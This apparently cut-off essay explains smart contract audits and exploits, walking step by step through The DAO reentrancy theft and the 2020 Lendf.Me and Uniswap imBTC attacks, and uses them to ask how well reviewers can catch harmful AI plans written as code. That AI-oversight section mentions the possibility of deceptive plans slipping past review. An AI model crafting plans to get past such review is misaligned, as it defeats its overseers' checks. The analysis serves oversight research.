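# Exploits of public, audited smart contracts and what they teach about reviewing AI plans written as code

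## Smart contracts, audits and AI plans written as code

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs when someone sends it a transaction. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. Each computer applies the same transactions in the same order and gets the same result, so no single operator can quietly change an entry. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, and people use it to run exchanges, lending pools and voting systems without a company as intermediary. This field is called decentralised finance, or DeFi. Santagata (2025), head of marketing at the audit firm OpenZeppelin, cites figures from the data site DeFiLlama showing that smart contract hacks have caused over $9 billion in losses, including $1.2 billion in 2024.

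Some of that money was in contracts whose code anyone could read and paid specialists had already reviewed. This is relevant outside finance because some AI researchers have proposed a similar arrangement, in which an AI would write down its plan, possibly as a program, and people or other programs would read it before anything ran.

### How a contract runs

Smart contracts are usually compared to vending machines, which release a snack when someone puts in the right money and makes the right selection. The comparison comes from the computer scientist Nick Szabo. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives a short working example of such a machine in Solidity, the language developers use for most Ethereum contracts. The machine starts with 100 cupcakes. Anyone can buy them by calling the `purchase` function and sending at least one ether (Ethereum's currency)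 per cupcake. The function checks the payment and the stock, then moves the cupcakes from the machine's count to the buyer's. Only the owner can add stock, by calling `refill`. The contract has its own address and balance, and it stores its records, which programmers call its state, alongside its code.

Contracts never start by themselves. A user's account sends a transaction that calls a function in one contract, and that contract may call others. *Smart Contracts*, a set of study notes on Ethereum, describes transactions as atomic, meaning that either the whole transaction takes effect or none of it does, however many contracts it runs through. If a buyer sends half an ether for a cupcake, the payment check fails and the records stay as they were. When several contracts are involved, an error that none of them handles undoes the changes made by all of them.

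Calling another contract is riskier than it may look. Solidity's *Security Considerations* explains that when contract A calls contract B, A hands over control to B. B's code, which the author of A may never have seen, then determines what happens until it finishes.

Nobody can reverse a transaction once it has gone through, and the code at an address normally doesn't change either. Token holders rely on this, since it means nobody can change the token's rules while they hold it. But it also means developers may be unable to fix a bug by putting a corrected version at the same address, as *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026) notes. Many projects therefore use a proxy. Users call the proxy, which keeps the same address, and it passes each call to a separate implementation contract that holds the logic. To upgrade, an administrator points the proxy at a new implementation.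 This lets developers fix bugs, but someone who has read the current implementation hasn't read the code that may later replace it. Real DeFi systems also often span multiple addresses, according to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), and an analyst first has to work out how the addresses, code and storage fit together.

### Three kinds of visibility

People who call a smart contract "public" may mean its bytecode, its source code or its state, and some of these help a reviewer much more than others.

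Bytecode is the compiled form of a program, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs. Anyone can download a contract's bytecode, but few people can follow it. Compilation removes much of what makes a program readable, and nobody can recover the original source from the bytecode alone, as Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* explains.

Developers therefore publish their source code, and services such as Etherscan and Sourcify compile it with the original settings and compare the result with the bytecode deployed on the blockchain. The industry calls this "source code verification", an unfortunate name, because the check shows only that the source matches the deployed program, not that the program is correct. *Verifying smart contracts*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, describes two kinds of match. The weaker kind ignores comments and variable names, which do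 not affect the instructions that run, so a dishonest developer can publish source with misleading comments and still get a match. An exact match also compares a fingerprint of the original files, which the compiler appends to the bytecode, so it detects even a one-byte change. Most developers do not know about exact matches, and the weaker kind has been more common.

The services that match source code to bytecode have had faults too. *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2024) reports 19 exploitable flaws across Etherscan, Sourcify and Blockscout. In one, an attacker deployed a malicious contract and a harmless one, then submitted the harmless source under a doctored file path. Sourcify's database overwrote the malicious source with the harmless one, so visitors to the malicious contract's address saw harmless code. The providers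 confirmed 15 of the flaws and had patched 10 by publication. The Dafny project (2025), which develops a language for writing provable programs, warns that compilers can introduce errors, so even when source and bytecode match perfectly, the bytecode may do something the source does not.

Most of the Ethereum contracts that people actually use have published source code. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) found that only 15% of the 50,000 busiest contracts lacked it, though Ma and colleagues report that developers had manually verified less than 1% of all contracts on Etherscan. The two figures probably differ so much because most deployed contracts are copies of one another. *SCDBench* (2026) drew a million deployed contracts at random and found only 37,653 distinct programs among them. Once source is matched to one contract, Etherscan automatically extends the match to others with the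 same bytecode.

A contract's state is the data it works on, such as balances, prices, settings and the list of administrators. All of it is public. Solidity's `private` keyword only stops other contracts from reading a variable, and anyone who inspects the blockchain can still read it. A reviewer can therefore see every value in the state at the time of the review, but the contract will run later on different values, some of which an attacker may have chosen.

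### What an audit delivers

An audit is a time-limited review of a specified version of code by outside specialists. Santagata's account of OpenZeppelin's procedure gives a fair idea of what a client pays for. The firm and the client first agree on the commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, and on the scope, meaning the files and questions the audit covers. At least two auditors then go through the code line by line, with help from automated scanners. In their report, the auditors grade each finding as critical, high, medium, low or informational and recommend a fix. They check one round of fixes before issuing the final version. In 2024 the firm did 400 audits and found more than 190 critical or high-severity issues, roughly one for every two audits. These are the vendor's own figures, but they are good evidence that audits find serious issues.

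Other firms do it differently, and no official standard sets out what an audit must contain. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) examined 160 public reports from 26 large audit firms. All of the reports listed detailed findings and 90% had a section on scope, but only 26% defined their severity grades, and only one report (0.6%) had a section that identified the version of the code. The study probably undercounts reports that identify the version, because the people classifying the reports worked largely from section headings and could have missed a commit hash mentioned elsewhere in the text. In a further sample of 14 reports from smaller firms, 6 gave a version. Even so, readers of many reports cannot tell which code the auditors reviewed.

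This has cost people money. Team Finance lost about $14.5 million in 2022 through a function that its developers had added after the audit. Uranium Finance had a different problem in 2021: an audit had found the fatal arithmetic bug but graded it as low severity. The developers later recognised it as critical and wrote a fix, and an attacker took about $50 million from the unfixed version shortly before the new one was due to go live. Qasse and colleagues use both cases to argue for stricter reports. A better report might well have helped Uranium's users. It is less clear that it would have helped Team Finance's, who needed someone to review the new function. (How often audited contracts get robbed is a question of its own, which Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, and Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, have studied with thousands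 of reports and findings.)

### Reading, fuzzing and proving

Reviewers have three main ways to look for faults, and the cupcake machine is small enough to try all of them. Take one invariant, that is, a property that should hold after every operation. Let $S$ be the number of cupcakes that all accounts hold, including the machine's own, and let $R$ be the number that the owner has added through `refill`. Then it should always be true that

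$$S = 100 + R.$$

A manual reviewer reads `purchase`, sees that it subtracts an amount from one account and adds it to another, and concludes that $S$ does not change. This is easy in a contract with two functions but harder when different people wrote the relevant lines in different files.

Fuzzing means testing with generated inputs. A program generates thousands of sequences of calls with random senders and amounts, runs them, and compares $S$ with $100 + R$ after each step. If the two ever differ, the fuzzer prints the sequence that caused it. But a clean run only covers the sequences the fuzzer tried, and the amount in a single call can take $2^{256}$ different values.

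Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code satisfies a stated property for every input the model covers. The proof here is by induction. At the start, the machine holds 100 cupcakes, nobody else holds any and $R$ is zero, so the equation is true. Suppose it is true before a call. A call to `purchase` changes neither side, a call to `refill` raises both sides by the same number, and a call that fails changes nothing. No other function changes the counts, so the equation is true after any number of calls in any order.

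Software can produce many such proofs, and the search for a proof can turn up real bugs. Certora (2022), which sells a proving tool, gives the example of Trident, a contract that manages trading pools. A pool should have both funds and shareholders, or neither. The tool found a way to break this rule before the contract went live, and the developers dealt with the bug.

The cupcake proof is correct, but the contract has no function that pays ether out, so whatever customers pay in is locked there for good. (The code is only a teaching example, so this does no harm.) The invariant is about cupcakes, so proving it could not reveal the problem. Someone would have to write down a second property, such as that the owner can always withdraw the takings, and the proof of that would fail. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, explains that a proof can only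 show whether a contract meets its specification, the separate statement of what the code is supposed to do. A developer with a poor specification may come away believing that the contract has no bugs.

The proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the contract, including that the compiler works and that nobody has put the machine behind a proxy and swapped its code. If the machine took payment in another project's token instead of ether, `purchase` would have to call the token's contract, and the proof would need an assumption about what that contract does. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* explains that the proving tool included with Solidity treats every call to another contract as a call to unknown code that can do anything, because the contract at that address may differ from the one the developer had in mind. Fewer properties are provable under this approach,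 a difficulty that Bräm, Eilers and colleagues describe as characteristic of smart contracts. A verifier who assumes that the token behaves well can prove more, but the result holds only as long as that assumption is true.

### Combinations, loans and votes

Composability is the ability of contracts to call and build on one another without permission. For example, a new lending service can look up prices on an existing exchange without notifying the exchange. Ethereum's page on *Smart contract composability* compares contracts to Lego bricks and counts composability among the platform's main attractions. A reviewer can therefore never have a complete list of the programs that may interact with the one under review, because someone can always write another.

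Flash loans depend on composability and all-or-nothing transactions. The borrower puts up no collateral but has to repay within the same transaction. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction is undone, including the loan, so the lender risks very little. An honest trader might borrow a large sum, buy a token where it is cheap, sell it where it is expensive, repay the loan and keep the difference. An attacker can borrow just as easily. A reviewer therefore cannot dismiss an attack just because it would require fifty million dollars, since almost anyone can borrow that much for the length of one transaction.

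Many protocols (sets of contracts that together provide one service) let the holders of a special token decide on changes by voting on governance proposals, which are written as code. If a proposal passes, it runs with authority over the protocol and may be able to change its settings, replace its contracts or move its funds. The code that runs the voting also needs review. Qasse and colleagues report that after a 2022 attack on the Beanstalk protocol through its governance system, the auditor said the governance code involved had not been audited before release. A protocol may also add a timelock, an enforced delay between the approval of an action and its execution. During the delay, anyone can read what is about to run, and users who dislike it can withdraw their money, but urgent repairs have to wait too.

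Among smart contracts, governance proposals are probably the most similar to AI plans written as code, because they are also programs that someone submits for approval and that then act with real power.

### Plans that others read before they run

In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, argued for what he called the open agency model, which splits planning and action into separate roles. Some AI models generate a variety of proposals, others criticise them and help people choose, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks with budgets and schedules. Much writing on AI risk instead describes a single powerful agent that forms its plans internally and acts on them. Drexler had large, slow undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. One very capable model could in principle fill several of the roles.

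The plan's location matters most for the comparison with smart contracts. A unitary agent's plan may be internal and opaque, but in an open agency the plan has to leave the model that produced it so that another component can act on it, which gives people something to inspect. Drexler claims "with caveats" that humans will be able to interpret such plans, and adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

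A code plan is a strict version of this idea. An AI system states what it will do by writing a program, which must be approved before it runs. Drexler's model does not require plans to be code, but the component that executes a plan in English has to interpret it, and may interpret it differently from the reviewer. If the plan is a program, the reviewer can read, test and try to prove things about the same text that will run.

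Some critics doubt that inspecting the plan is enough, because a plan does not show why the model chose it. They would also examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Another criticism is that choosing among plans conveys little about what reviewers want. Picking the best of four billion proposals would supply about 32 bits of information, or four bytes, while the plan for a difficult task is at least kilobytes long. Nearly everything in the approved plan would still come from the model that wrote it, though reviewers could contribute more through feedback and revision. Neither criticism addresses how well reviewers can spot a harmful plan when they can read all of it.

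Smart contracts provide evidence about how much safety comes from being able to read all the code in advance. In many ways, the conditions favor the reviewer. A single Ethereum contract can be no larger than 24 kilobytes, the rules of the machine that runs it are public, and the sums at stake give people a strong reason to look hard. But thieves can also read the code, and they can take as long as they like. The first large test came in 2016 with an investment fund called The DAO.

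## The DAO, 2016: public code with no separate specification

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. People sent ether to a smart contract in return for tokens, and token holders voted on which projects the fund should pay for. The name stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation", a general term for a group that runs on rules written into a contract. In *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned*, Jentzsch (2016) writes that his company, a German start-up called Slock.it, was building locks that could take payment over the blockchain and needed money. Its developers wrote a simple crowdfunding contract, then kept giving the token holders more power, until Slock.it was only one of many companies that could apply to the fund. DuPont (2017) dates the start of this work to June 2015 and Jentzsch's white paper describing the design to March 2016.

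The token sale opened on 30 April 2016 and lasted 27 days. It raised about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million. This was about a seventh of all ether in existence and the most any crowdfunding campaign had raised. Jentzsch writes that it was ten times what anyone had expected.

### Who had read the code

Slock.it published the source code so that anyone could audit it. It also announced that the security firm Deja Vu Security had reviewed the generic framework that anyone could use to start such a fund. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) quotes this announcement and the promoters' statement that they assumed the base contract was secure "due to the community verification and a private security audit".

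Another reviewer was the person who designed and implemented Solidity, according to *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, a post on the blog Hacking Distributed by Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer science professor at Cornell University. Sirer doesn't name the reviewer, but it was probably Christian Reitwiessner, Solidity's main developer, whom Slock.it listed as an adviser in its proposal for securing The DAO. If so, the reviewer was about as well qualified as anyone, though perhaps not fully independent.

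The fund also had eleven curators, well-known people from the Ethereum community, including Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin. A project could receive money only if five curators had signed to put its address on an approved list. Their job was to stop malicious proposals, such as one in which the holders of 53% of the tokens voted to pay themselves the whole fund. They had no control over the process for leaving the fund, which the attacker eventually used to take the money.

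### The call for a moratorium

On 26 May, as the sale was ending, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) used *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* to ask the curators to approve no projects until the developers had changed the rules. Zamfir was himself a curator. The three had read the design closely and listed seven concerns, all about how the rules would lead investors to behave.

The first was a bias against voting no. Anyone who voted could not sell their tokens or leave until the vote closed. An investor who disliked a proposal could either leave early and be safe, or vote against it and lose money if it passed anyway. Supporters did not face this choice. Mark and colleagues expected opponents to abstain or vote late, which would let a large investor wait until the last moment and then vote through a proposal that paid him. One investor already held 7.7% of the votes, and a small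 proposal could pass with little more than 10%.

Other concerns were about how investors left The DAO, which never paid them out directly. They had to "split", which meant moving their share into a new child DAO and waiting for it to open. During the wait, an attacker could buy into someone's child DAO and, with 53% of its tokens, block every payment and demand a ransom. Mark and colleagues also described ways to frighten holders into selling their tokens cheaply, or into leaving so that those who stayed kept certain surplus funds. A cartel could loot the fund through many ordinary-looking proposals. An attacker could also use a long vote to trap investors and a shorter one to spend their money.

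The paper never mentions reentrancy, which means calling a contract again before its earlier call has finished updating its records. But Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, writes that the attacker exploited "some of the vulnerabilities we warned about". He may be thinking of the exit procedure, which the paper did call open to attack, but the attacks it described there were different.

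The omission wasn't for lack of expertise. Sirer's article credits his colleague Andrew Miller with a warning about reentrant contracts in August 2014, and Mark and colleagues thank both Miller and Jentzsch for comments on the 2016 paper. But their paper was about whether The DAO's rules gave investors good reasons to vote honestly, not whether the code carried out those rules. Someone can answer the first question very well without noticing the order in which a function does its bookkeeping.

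### How one exit could pay out many times

To leave The DAO, a token holder filed a split proposal, waited at least seven days and then called a function named `splitDAO`. The result of the vote made no difference. In outline, the function did this:

```
splitDAO:
    share = balances[caller] * splitBalance / splitSupply
    send share to the caller's child DAO
    withdrawRewardFor(caller)
    totalSupply = totalSupply - balances[caller]
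    balances[caller] = 0
```

The first line calculates how much ether the caller should get. `splitBalance` and `splitSupply` are the fund's amounts of ether and tokens, which The DAO recorded once, when someone first used that split proposal. The second line moves the ether. The third pays the caller's portion of any profits the fund has made, and the last two cancel the caller's tokens.

The third line causes the problem because paying another contract also runs the recipient's code. By then, `splitDAO` has already sent the caller's share, but the records still show the caller with a full set of tokens. If the recipient's code calls `splitDAO` again, the function calculates the same share and sends it a second time.

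Suppose a small fund has 1,000 ether and 1,000 tokens, and an attacker holds 10 tokens. A normal split would move 10 ether and cancel the 10 tokens. Instead, the attacker uses a contract that responds to each payment by calling `splitDAO` again, and stops after five calls.

| Call | Attacker's tokens on record | Ether moved to the child DAO | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
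| 2 | 10 | 10 | 980 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 970 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 960 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 950 |

The calls finish only now, starting with the fifth, which cancels the 10 tokens and leaves nothing for the other four to cancel. The attacker has turned 10 tokens into 50 ether, and everyone else has 990 tokens backed by 950 ether.

Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, so the real attacker could multiply the money only about thirtyfold this way before losing the tokens. To avoid losing them, the attacker's contract used the DAO's ordinary `transfer` function during the innermost call to send its tokens to a second account. When the nested calls finished, they cleared an account that was already empty, and the second account could send the tokens back for another round. The share never shrank, because the formula used totals from before the attack. In the example, twenty rounds of five calls would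 take all 1,000 ether.

The standard remedy is to update the records before paying. The guide *Known Attacks* gives a short example that copies the amount owed into a temporary variable, sets the balance to zero, and then sends the money. A second call then pays nothing because the balance is already zero. Fixing `splitDAO` this way would have taken slightly more care than moving two lines up, because The DAO also used the token balance to calculate the caller's profits. Both sums would have had to be calculated before the balance was cleared.

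The other remedy is a lock, which programmers call a mutex. The contract sets a flag when a function starts and clears it when the function ends, and any call that arrives in between fails. Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) advises developers to lock every function, including those that make no outside calls. In The DAO, for example, a lock on `splitDAO` alone would have stopped the attacker from nesting splits, but the attacker could still have called `transfer` during a split to save the tokens from cancellation, then split again afterwards.

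Checking an invariant may not be enough either. The same post discusses a 31-line token contract, written by Peter Borah as a warning, whose functions all check that the contract holds at least as much ether as its records show. An attacker can begin a withdrawal, deposit the same ether again before it finishes, and move the credit to a second address. The contract then holds more ether than its records show, which passes the check, and the attacker can drain the excess. An earlier version required the two amounts to be equal, which would have prevented this attack, but anyone could have disabled that version by sending it a tiny unrecorded payment.

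The Hacking Distributed post proposes that Ethereum forbid reentrant calls unless a contract opts in. Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, worried that a complete ban would produce new surprises. He also pointed out that an exchange open to any token has to call contracts its developers have never seen, and he wanted compilers to warn about such calls unless the code had a lock. In 2020, attackers exploited this sort of call at Uniswap and Lendf.Me, using tokens that run code supplied by the tokens' users.

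### The warnings in June

Besides Miller's warning, the security firm Least Authority had identified reentrancy as a danger to applications when it audited Ethereum's virtual machine. The subject came up again in early June 2016. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) traces the news to the GitHub user chriseth (Reitwiessner), who, in the words of Peter Vessenes of the Blockchain Foundation, "casually pointed out a terrible, terrible attack on wallet contracts".

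On 9 June Vessenes published a post warning that any contract that tracked users' balances was probably vulnerable unless its developers had been very careful. The next day Reitwiessner (2016) explained the problem in *Smart Contract Security*, a post on Ethereum's official blog, using the example of an auction that refunds losing bidders. If the auction pays with Solidity's `send`, the recipient gets too little gas (the fee that pays for computation) to call back and take a second payment. If it pays with `call.value`, which The DAO used, the recipient can call back and collect the refund again. Reitwiessner gave the correct fix, clearing the refund before sending it, but mentioned The DAO's contract only to explain why it froze voters' tokens.

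Developers at Maker, another Ethereum project, read Vessenes's post and tried the attack successfully on their own contract. A member of The DAO's forum called eththrowa saw their report and found the same flaw in the function that paid out The DAO's profits. Slock.it had a fix within about a day. On 12 June its founder Stephen Tual published a post whose title began "No DAO funds at risk". ForkLog quotes him thanking eththrowa for proving once again that open development leads to the "rapid identification, isolation and resolution" of vulnerabilities.

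Tual offered his reassurance because The DAO had not yet made any profits, so the account that eththrowa's attack would have drained was empty. But the attacker needed only a payment that would run the attacker's code in the middle of `splitDAO`. Even a payment of zero would do, because The DAO called the recipient regardless of the amount.

The fix also missed this. In `withdrawRewardFor`, the developers had correctly applied the standard remedy by moving the line that recorded the payout above the line that made it. They did not reorder `splitDAO`, which calls `withdrawRewardFor` and only then clears the token balance. With the fix in place, a second payout of profits would have been zero, but The DAO would still have made the call, so the attack on `splitDAO` would still have worked. A reviewer who read the functions one at a time could have passed both, assuming that `withdrawRewardFor`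 was safe because it updated its own records before paying.

The fix was only a proposal, which The DAO's roughly 23,000 members had to adopt by a vote. Gerard, in *The DAO*, puts the time needed to change the code at two weeks, but only eight days passed between Vessenes's post and the theft. The attacker had to wait a week between filing a split proposal and using it, so the proposal, titled "Lonely, so Lonely", must have been public by 10 June, two days before Tual's post, but nobody seems to have found it suspicious.

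The theft began on 17 June. Published estimates of the loss range from $40 million to $60 million, mostly because people made them at different times. Sirer, writing that day, counted a little over 2 million ether and valued it at about $20 each. The final count was about 3.6 million. According to Gerard, the news pushed the price of ether from $21.50 down to $15, so the stolen ether was worth about $77 million before the theft and $54 million after it. Gerard's own figure of $50 million is close to the lower value. The day after the theft began, Morris (2016) reported a loss of "more than $60 million" in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, which is between the two values. Figures of $150 million are for everything The DAO had raised, of which the attacker took a little under a third.

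### Whether it was a hack

On the day of the theft, Sirer wrote that he was not sure it counted as a hack. He argued that calling something a hack or a bug requires a specification of the wanted behaviour, and The DAO had none. Even its code had hardly any comments. In his view, the code itself set the terms, and the attacker had read it better than the developers had. He suspected that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it and told him that this was how programmatic money worked, so he argued that to be consistent they should call the theft "a job well done".

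The DAO's own terms supported him. According to its website, the code on the blockchain set out all the terms of the sale, English descriptions were for educational purposes only, and the code prevailed wherever the two disagreed. In its security proposal, Slock.it likewise called the plain-English text a convenience for token holders that was not meant to be binding. On a literal reading, anything the code allowed was within the rules, including five payments for one set of tokens.

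Still, it isn't hard to tell what the developers wanted `splitDAO` to do. The function calculates a proportional share, which would be pointless if the caller could collect it repeatedly. It then sets the caller's balance to zero, and one of its few comments reads "Burn DAO Tokens". Jentzsch's white paper also described the design in prose. Sirer himself had understood the intent three weeks earlier, when the moratorium paper explained that a split moves an investor's holdings into a child DAO and called several manoeuvres "attacks" although the code permitted them all.

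Buterin defined theft from a smart contract as a gap between implementation and intent, since without such a gap the "theft" would be a donation. He added that intent is complicated, and compared the difficulty to that of telling an AI what people value. He listed The DAO twice in his catalogue of faulty contracts, once under reentrancy and once under game-theoretic weaknesses so subtle that people disagreed over whether they were bugs. Listing it under both seems right, and it limits how far Sirer's argument goes. Nobody could settle what counted as abuse of the voting rules without a specification, but hardly anyone needed one to recognize that a function that paid the same share repeatedly was faulty.

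The theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart helped to found, also applies to The DAO's terms. Nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every situation, so it matters a great deal who gets to decide the cases an agreement leaves open. In a paper contract the gap is usually visible, because the text doesn't cover the case, and a court can ask what the parties meant. A program always does something, even in a case nobody foresaw. The DAO's code gave a definite result for a nested split although its developers had never considered one, so that result didn't reflect anything people had agreed. In practice, a clause that makes the code prevail gives the right to decide such cases to whoever finds them first, and few investors can have understood that they were agreeing to this.

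So Sirer's argument is a weak defence of the attacker but a much stronger criticism of the review. Deja Vu Security and the other reviewers had no independent statement of what the code was meant to do, so they had to infer it from the code. A one-sentence specification might have been enough, such as "a split moves the holder's share once and cancels the corresponding tokens." A tester could have turned that into a check and run it against a recipient that calls back into the contract. The tester would still have had to think of such a recipient, but by 2016 people who knew Ethereum well had been discussing them for nearly two years.

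*Smart contracts beyond the age of innocence*, a Bentham's Gaze article written on the day of the theft, is more pessimistic about how much a reader can foresee. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that precise code must have obvious consequences, but it explains little about The DAO. People can still prove things about particular programs, and anyone who read three functions together and asked what the recipient might do could have seen this flaw.

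### The rescue and the fork

The attacker couldn't spend the ether yet because it was in a child DAO, which had to go through the same 27-day funding period as any new fund before it could pay anyone. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, announced this within hours of the theft, and two days later he wrote that the wait had greatly reduced the harm. The developers had included the wait so that a new fund could sell its tokens, not to guard against theft. In May, the first repair that Mark and colleagues suggested was a function for instant withdrawal, which would have protected investors from stalkers. If the developers had added one with the same mistake, the attacker could have withdrawn the ether on the day of the theft.

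The delay hurt honest investors too. They could not withdraw their money as soon as they heard the news, and a split would only have moved it into a child DAO with the same flaw, where the attacker could follow them. A group of friendly hackers therefore used the attacker's exploit to move the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, into a child DAO that they controlled. Their calls were of the same kind as the thief's. The rescue differed from the theft in what each side meant to do with the money, and no reader of the code could have learned that from the transactions.

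Buterin's announcement also proposed a soft fork, which would tighten Ethereum's rules to invalidate any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. It was due to start on 30 June. On 28 June, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer showed on Hacking Distributed (2016) that the new rule would open Ethereum itself to attack. Computers on the network would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the frozen ether, and would then discard it without collecting a fee. Anyone could have flooded them with long calculations that ended in a forbidden transfer. Public review of the code, under great time pressure, had found the flaw two days before the start date, and the developers dropped the plan.

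That left a hard fork, a change of rules that the old software would reject. The 27 days ended on 14 July, but the attacker then needed a vote inside the child DAO, which took at least another week. On 20 July the new software moved the ether from The DAO and its children into a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. Other transactions stayed as they were, although people often describe the fork as rolling back the blockchain. Sirer, who had suggested a month earlier calling the theft a job well done, celebrated with Buterin.

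The DAO had advertised itself as running on "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", and people who held that "code is law" opposed the fork because they thought the attacker should keep the money. Some said that intent was irrelevant if the code allowed the transfer. Others, Gerard reports, argued that badly written contracts had to be allowed to fail, or nobody could trust the market. Sirer had raised a similar worry on the day of the theft, asking how smart contracts would be better than paper ones if people could reverse them. Several leading figures at the Ethereum Foundation, which backed the fork, also had a conflict of interest because they were curators of The DAO or had money in it.

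Bentham's Gaze, by contrast, suggested that contracts protecting large sums should have some outside check, possibly a social one, before much money could move. The fork was a crude version of such a check, which Ethereum's users improvised after the exploit. Despite what the terms on The DAO's website said about the code, the fork showed that when a case arose that nobody had foreseen, the decision belonged to the people who chose which software to run.

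Some of them chose the old software. Their blockchain, on which the attacker kept the ether, became Ethereum Classic. Sirer puts its market value in 2026 at far less than 1% of Ethereum's. This suggests that most users tolerated the exception, though many may have just followed the developers. Ethereum has not reversed a theft in this way since.

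## Lendf.Me and Uniswap, 2020: components that became unsafe in combination

One team wrote all the functions that the thief used against The DAO, so a reviewer could have read them together. In April 2020, attackers used reentrancy against the exchange Uniswap and the lending protocol Lendf.Me, this time exploiting code written by separate teams. Both services held imBTC, a token that the exchange Tokenlon had helped create. Each imBTC represented one bitcoin.

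### A transfer that runs the sender's code

Most tokens on Ethereum follow the ERC-20 standard, which lists the functions a token contract must have. One of them, `transferFrom`, lets a service collect tokens that a user has approved for it. Because every ERC-20 token has the same functions, a service can accept a new token without new code. In an ordinary token, `transferFrom` lowers one balance, raises another and does nothing else.

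imBTC also followed a newer standard, ERC-777, which Dafflon, Baylina and Shababi (2017) set out in *EIP-777*. They wanted to give holders more control and to stop people from losing tokens by sending them to contracts that couldn't handle them. Their solution was hooks, functions that the token contract calls whenever tokens move. A holder can register a `tokensToSend` hook, which runs before the balances change and can block the transfer. A recipient can register a `tokensReceived` hook, which runs afterwards.

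Dafflon and colleagues call the standard backward compatible with ERC-20, and such a token does have all the functions that an older service calls. But transfers made through those functions still trigger the hooks. A service that calls `transferFrom` on imBTC therefore runs code chosen by the sender before the sender's tokens have moved.

### How a deposit of one became a deposit of ten

Lendf.Me, run by a company called dForce, took deposits of various tokens and let people borrow one token against a deposit of another. Its code was a slightly modified copy of the first version of Compound, a better-known lending protocol. In outline, its deposit function did this:

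```
supply(amount):
    old = record[caller]
    token.transferFrom(caller, this contract, amount)
    record[caller] = old + amount
```

The function reads the depositor's balance before the transfer and writes the new balance afterward. The security firm Valid Network published an analysis on HackerNoon showing what an attacker with 10 imBTC could do between those two steps.

| Step | imBTC in the attacker's wallet | Attacker's deposit on record |
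|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 |
| Deposit 9 in the normal way | 1 | 9 |
| Start depositing 1 more; `supply` reads the old balance, 9 | 1 | 9 |
| From inside the hook, withdraw 9 | 10 | 0 |
| The transfer of 1 goes through | 9 | 0 |
| `supply` writes 9 + 1 | 9 | 10 |

The withdrawal correctly reduced the record to zero, but the deposit then overwrote it with a sum based on the stale balance. The attacker ended up with 9 imBTC in hand and a claim on 10 more, despite having only 1 on deposit.

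The attacker can deposit 8 of the 9 again, which brings the record to 18, and repeat the trick with the 1 that is left. The record roughly doubles each round until the contract has no more imBTC to pay out. This fits the timeline that Emilio Frangella, an engineer at the rival lending protocol Aave, gave in The Defiant's *Hackers Steal $25 Million in Hours and Then Return the Funds*. The attacker started with about 0.0002 imBTC at 00:58 UTC on 19 April and had 290, worth around $2 million, 24 minutes later. That growth would take about twenty doublings. The attacker then used the false deposits as collateral to borrow nearly everything else that Lendf.Me held. Lendf.Me relied only on its own records when it made these loans and did not check whether the imBTC behind them existed.

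Developers who had learned from The DAO to update records before paying someone might still have missed this, because `supply` collected a payment instead of making one. The same remedies would still have worked. Writing the new balance before collecting the tokens would have kept the record accurate, and so would a lock on both `supply` and `withdraw`.

### The stale price at Uniswap

Someone had emptied Uniswap's imBTC pool the day before. Each token on Uniswap V1 had its own exchange contract, with one reserve of the token and one of ether. Ignoring the fee, a contract with $E$ ether and $T$ tokens paid a seller of $x$ tokens

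$$\frac{E\,x}{T+x}$$

ether, which keeps the product of the two reserves constant.

Suppose the reserves are 30 ether and 5,000 tokens, and someone sells 2,500 tokens twice. The first sale pays 10 ether and leaves reserves of 20 ether and 7,500 tokens. The second pays 5 ether, for a total of 15. But the contract sent the ether before it collected the tokens. If the seller starts the second sale from inside the hook, the contract has paid out 10 ether but still holds only 5,000 tokens, so the second sale pays 6.67 ether instead of 5. OpenZeppelin calculated that with the same starting reserves, 20 nested sales of 350 tokens would pay about 22.2 ether, compared with 17.4 for 20 ordinary sales.

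The Lendf.Me attacker created a false record, while the Uniswap attacker got a false price. The Uniswap pool lost about $300,000, according to DeFi Rate's *imBTC Uniswap Pool Drained For ~$300k In ETH*.

Frangella put Lendf.Me's loss at $24.6 million. The attacker returned all of it within days, probably under pressure. The attacker had swapped some of the tokens through the exchange 1inch. Its staff found the same Chinese IP address before each trade, along with details of the attacker's computer. Quantstamp's *How the dForce hacker used reentrancy to steal 25 million* reports that the exchange gave this information to the authorities in Singapore. By the end of the month, dForce said it had repaid every user (CoinDesk, 2020).

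### What people knew beforehand

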